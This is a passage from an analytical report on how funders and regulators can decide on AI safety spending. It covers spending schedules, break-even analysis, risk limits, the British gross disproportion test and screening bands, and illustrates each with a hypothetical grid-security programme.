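Consider a funder with a threshold of $5 million this year and a 5% return on its savings. It should plan to pay up to $5.25 million next year if there is no chance that the money will come too late. A 20% chance of that lowers the limit to $4.2 million. The funder then spends more this year and accepts some grants that are more expensive than any it expects to make next year. If it expects to find plenty of work at $2.5 million next year, it should save more and lower this year's threshold.

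Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool to find such a schedule. They tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time. These figures predate both the recent growth in funding and most of the price fall that Roodman and Bye measured.

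Not all work can wait for lower prices. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) points out that some work is worth more early, such as work that has to happen in a fixed sequence, and some is worth more late, because people can choose better projects once they see the threat more clearly. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers when an AI company should schedule a 12-month pause for safety research. Waiting lets stronger models do the research but provides no protection against earlier dangers. Even if research became three times as productive over the period, that alone would not change the best starting date. Waiting is better only if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge would also have become less useful by the time it was needed.

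Cheaper AI labour also doesn't guarantee that safety researchers can get enough compute. Roodman and Bye track prices for a fixed level of performance, but research on the newest models has to use those models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A safety group that needs the same chips could face a rising shadow price of compute even as the price of each answer falls.

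## Break-even tests, risk limits and other decision rules

A ranking by net benefit is only as reliable as the estimates of effect it uses, and for safety programmes those estimates can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Regulators and industries that deal with rare disasters often use rules that don't require such accurate estimates. This section applies four of these rules to a hypothetical programme.

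The programme would spend $50 million finding and repairing flaws in an electricity grid's software to protect it from attackers who use AI. The operator's best guess is that the grid faces a 10% chance of a serious attack over the next ten years, and that an attack would have a 4% chance of causing a winter blackout that killed 1,000 people. The repairs would lower that 4% to 1%, so the chance of a blackout over the decade would fall from 0.4% to 0.1%. This reduction of 30 basis points would avert three expected deaths, worth $30 million at $10 million per life, so the programme's INB is −$20 million. But the 4% and the 1% are guesses, and other plausible guesses would make the INB positive.

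### Break-even analysis

In break-even analysis, the analyst doesn't estimate the programme's effect but works out how large it would have to be:

required effect = ΔC / λ

The lives lost in a blackout are valued at $10 billion, so averting each basis point of risk is worth $1 million. The programme must avert 50 basis points to break even, but the total risk is only 40. On these figures, it can't pay for itself by saving lives, even if the repairs make the grid invulnerable. This conclusion requires an estimate of the starting risk, but not of how well the repairs would work. If attacks succeed 20% of the time, the risk is 200 basis points, and the programme breaks even by removing a quarter of it.

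The programme might also prevent smaller losses. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a regular feature of complex systems, and that their total cost could be very large even if each is far smaller than a national catastrophe. He cites his earlier work with David Frelinger, which described plausible incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. If the grid repairs also prevented twenty incidents costing $1 million each, that would add $20 million to the $30 million from lives saved, and the programme would break even.

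RAND, the American research organisation where Jackson works, has applied similar reasoning to AI policy. RAND's topic page *September 11 2001 terrorist attacks* lists an October 2025 report on what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. A March 2026 RAND study used break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be worthwhile under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a page on the public discussion site Society Speaks.

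In an example with invented figures, a government is considering spending $10 billion on such research and expects AI incidents to cost the country $200 billion over ten years. The research breaks even if it prevents 5% of those losses. If it also adds $4 billion of benefits by making AI useful in more places, preventing 3% is enough. People who disagree about the size of the losses can each calculate their own break-even point and judge whether the research is likely to reach it.

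The required effect depends heavily on the disaster and on who pays. The table compares two possible funders of a $50 million programme: the US government, valuing each American life at $10 million as Jones does, and a donor who could save a life elsewhere for $5,000. All the victims in the first two rows are Americans. In the last row, the government counts 340 million Americans and the donor counts 8 billion people.

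| Disaster | Reduction the government needs | Reduction the donor needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackout that kills 1,000 | 50 basis points | impossible |
| Attack that kills 1 million | 0.05 basis points | 100 basis points |
| Human extinction | 0.00015 basis points | 0.0125 basis points |

The donor could save 10,000 lives with $50 million, so even preventing a blackout that was certain to happen would not break even. The government's break-even figure for extinction, one chance in 68 million, is so low that a slight possibility of doing harm matters more than the cost. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the programme backfires and adds a basis point of risk, the expected increase in risk is 0.001 basis points, about seven times the break-even effect. A funder who checks only whether the programme could plausibly avert one chance in 68 million will miss this risk of harm.

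Break-even analysis needs a cost, a threshold and some idea of what effects are plausible, but not a single estimate of the effect. It mainly helps a funder decide whether to fund a programme at all. It can also test an upgrade, if the analyst divides the extra cost by λ. It can't rank independent programmes, because two that cost the same and address the same disaster have the same break-even point, even if their likely effects differ. To rank them, the funder would have to estimate how many times over each one meets its target. That multiple is the benefit-cost ratio, which requires an estimate of each programme's effect.

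### Risk limits

A risk limit caps the probability of a harm, whatever the cost of meeting it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews limits in other industries. The paper calls them risk thresholds, but they are probabilities, whereas λ is a price. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. For a member of the public, British nuclear regulators consider an annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

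Regulators have three main ways to choose such numbers. They can copy another industry, weigh costs against benefits, or look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. Koessler and colleagues found that most seem to copy, which may be why so many use one in a million a year for an individual's risk of death. Limits for disasters that kill many people at once vary far more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances is one in 10,000 a year, while a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations is one in a billion.

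The programme would lower the grid's risk from about four in 10,000 a year to one in 10,000. Whether that is enough under the British or Swiss figure doesn't depend on the monetary value placed on a life. Under the British figure, the operator would have to pay the $50 million, or find an equally effective alternative, even though the INB is negative. Under the Swiss figure, the risk would still be 100,000 times too high after the programme.

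However, applying a limit requires an estimate of the total risk, which a net-benefit calculation does not need. Two analysts who agree that the repairs avert 30 basis points can still disagree about whether the repaired grid meets the British limit. If one estimates the starting risk at 40 basis points and the other at 200, the first expects 10 to remain over the decade and the second expects 170.

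For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies use risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. The company chooses a limit, models how an AI system could lead to the harm, and then works out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. In the grid example, a serious attack happens about once a century, so no more than 1% of attacks can succeed if the grid is to meet the British limit. An AI company could require extra safeguards for any model that helps attackers break into such a grid more often than that. Testers can measure a success rate on a copy of the grid much more easily than they can estimate the probability of a blackout.

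By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues found no AI company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. That year, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could base on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Anthropic's 2026 ratings of "low" and "very low" risk concern harm more directly, but outsiders can't tell from them what probability the company would refuse to accept. The European Union's AI Act uses a still less direct measure, classing general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Their developers face stricter requirements.

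Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk limits, because the public bears the risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is more critical of the companies' role. It argues that AI technologists have replaced established safety methods with ill-defined alternatives and taken over life-or-death decisions about risk, at the expense of democratic control. It focuses mainly on military AI, where it predicts a race to the bottom on safety.

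A risk limit determines whether to act only for an operator who has to meet it. It also helps the operator choose between versions of an intervention, because they can buy the cheapest one that brings the risk under the limit. A foundation can't use it to decide which of several independent grants to make first.

### What a limit can cost

Economists object that enforcing a risk limit regardless of cost can avert less harm than spending the same money elsewhere. Suppose twenty other grids each have a nine-basis-point risk of a similar blackout over the decade, just under the British limit of about ten. Repairs would lower each grid's risk to two basis points at a cost of $2.5 million per grid, or $50 million in total. They would avert 14 expected deaths, compared with three from the original programme. A government that had only $50 million and spent it enforcing the limit would therefore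 avert 11 fewer expected deaths.

Limits that cover several risks together reduce this problem. American regulators used to set separate limits for the risks from explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure in rocket launches, each about 30 in a million. To simplify licensing, they replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is close to the sum of the three. A launch company can now accept more risk from debris if it reduces the toxic risk by as much, so it can choose whichever reduction is cheaper.

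The objection also assumes that the $50 million could go to the other grids. A government or foundation could redirect the money, but a private operator would usually keep it if the regulator didn't require the spending. In that case, dropping the limit saves nobody on the other twenty grids. The regulator should still ask whether three expected lives are worth $50 million, because the operator's money has other uses, but the comparison with 14 lives no longer applies.

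Defenders of limits also argue that people are entitled to protection from risks that others impose on them. The customers of the first grid face four times the permitted risk, and a lower risk for customers elsewhere doesn't compensate them. Some regulators already consider who bears the risk. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. This argument works best for local dangers. Extinction would kill everyone, so a cheaper way to lower its probability leaves no group with a higher risk than another. People can still object that AI companies take the profits while everyone shares the danger. That is a reason to make the companies pay for safety, but it doesn't justify choosing a more expensive way of providing it.

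A second defence is that limits are harder to manipulate. A company that fixes its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and it can't escape the limit by exaggerating the cost of safeguards. Koessler and colleagues accept the first advantage but warn that a limit gives companies a stronger reason to produce low estimates of risk. The grid's operator, for example, would save $50 million if it could persuade the regulator that attacks succeed 1% of the time instead of 4%. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, require outside assessors, or have different assessors estimate each step towards the harm. An assessor who judged only how often attacks succeed might not know what answer the operator needed.

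### The gross disproportion test

British safety law is a compromise between a fixed limit and an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under a framework that began with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, companies must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They can usually stop only when the cost of a further measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit, so a measure that costs slightly more than it is worth is still compulsory.

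One way to write the test is to multiply the benefit by a factor k greater than 1. The company may refuse a measure only if

ΔC > kλΔE

The words "grossly disproportionate" don't specify k. If we assume k is 3, the grid operator would have to spend up to $90 million to avert $30 million of harm. The $50 million programme is then compulsory, although it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, and its break-even effect falls from 50 basis points to about 17. An $80 million version that averted 35 basis points would add only $5 million of benefit for the extra $30 million. The added cost is six times the added benefit, which is more than k allows, so the operator could refuse the upgrade.

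If the estimates are right, society spends $50 million for $30 million of benefit under this rule. The case for the rule is that the estimates often come from the company that would have to pay, and the people at risk usually don't receive the money the company saves by doing less. If an operator understated the benefit by half, at $15 million, the most it had to spend would fall from $90 million to $45 million, and it would not have to spend the $50 million. A factor of 3 therefore protects against moderate bias but not large errors. Koessler and colleagues note that the principle may keep companies working to reduce risk, but that critics consider it vague and blame it for excessive caution and less innovation.

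The test needs all the inputs of a net-benefit calculation, plus a factor by which to multiply the benefits. It avoids treating a marginal failure as a reason to do nothing. Like a risk limit, it tells a company whether to adopt a measure and which version to choose. It is much less useful to a foundation with a fixed budget, because multiplying every benefit by 3 would not change the order of its independent proposals or increase its budget. The factor would also make little difference to a government that valued reducing extinction risk at $340 billion per basis point, since nearly every programme with a positive effect would pass without it.

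### Screening bands

British nuclear regulation combines these rules by sorting risks into three bands. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. A risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, the operator must reduce the risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

A funder can sort proposals in a similar way, into those to fund, those to study further and those to reject. The width of the middle band should depend on how far wrong the estimates could be. Suppose a government funder believes that its estimates of benefit are within a factor of 3 of the truth. A proposal with an estimated benefit-cost ratio above 3 then has a true ratio above 1, so the funder can approve it. A proposal with an estimated ratio below one third has a true ratio below 1, so the funder can reject it. (Foundations could instead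 use prices per basis point, with Sempere's lowest threshold and his ceiling as the two boundaries.)

The grid programme has a ratio of 30/50, or 0.6, so it belongs in the middle band. The funder might pay testers to attack a copy of the grid, provided the test costs less than the information is worth. If the testers found that 20% of attacks succeed, and the repairs would still lower this to 1%, the programme would avert 190 basis points. Its ratio would be 3.8, high enough to fund. If they found a success rate of 1.3%, the programme would avert only three basis points and the funder should reject it.

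Bands avoid close comparisons between proposals, which Baig's study showed people make badly. They still require estimates good enough to separate the clear cases. If the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 100, the middle band would run from 0.01 to 100 and might contain almost every proposal, in which case the funder would have postponed its decisions without making them easier.

Sorting into bands gives a rough answer to whether a programme is worth funding and a very rough order in which to fund independent programmes. It doesn't help much in choosing between versions of one programme, because two versions can fall into the same band even when the upgrade from one to the other is poor value. A funder may also have more top-band proposals than it can afford. Suppose it has $200 million and six $50 million programmes in the top band, with benefit-cost ratios of 20, 10, 6, 5, 4 and 4.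 Choosing the four highest would produce $2.05 billion of benefits, while drawing lots would produce about $1.63 billion on average, or 20% less. A more precise ranking could add at most that difference. If the estimates might be wrong by a factor of 3, the order of the last four programmes means little, and most of the gain comes from making sure that the first two get funded.
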